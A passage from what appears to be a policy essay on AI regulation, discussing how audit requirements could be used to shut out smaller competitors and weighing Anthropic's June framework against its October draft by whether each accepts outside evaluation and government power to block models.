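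This strategy works poorly for a small company through federal law, because both size tests would exempt its small rivals from the main duties. But a start-up that had paid for an outside audit might persuade hospitals to buy only from audited suppliers, which would shut out competitors whose models were just as safe. This would be a concern if the audit tested for biological weapons, but much less of one if it checked whether the model gave reliable clinical advice.

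One way to judge the motives of a company that volunteers for regulation is to check whether it supports duties it does not already meet. Anthropic's June framework does fairly well on that test, since it would give outside evaluators the right to publish criticism and make it possible for the government to block the company's models. The October draft does worse because it kept the disclosure that Anthropic already practises and made the power to block a model much harder to use.
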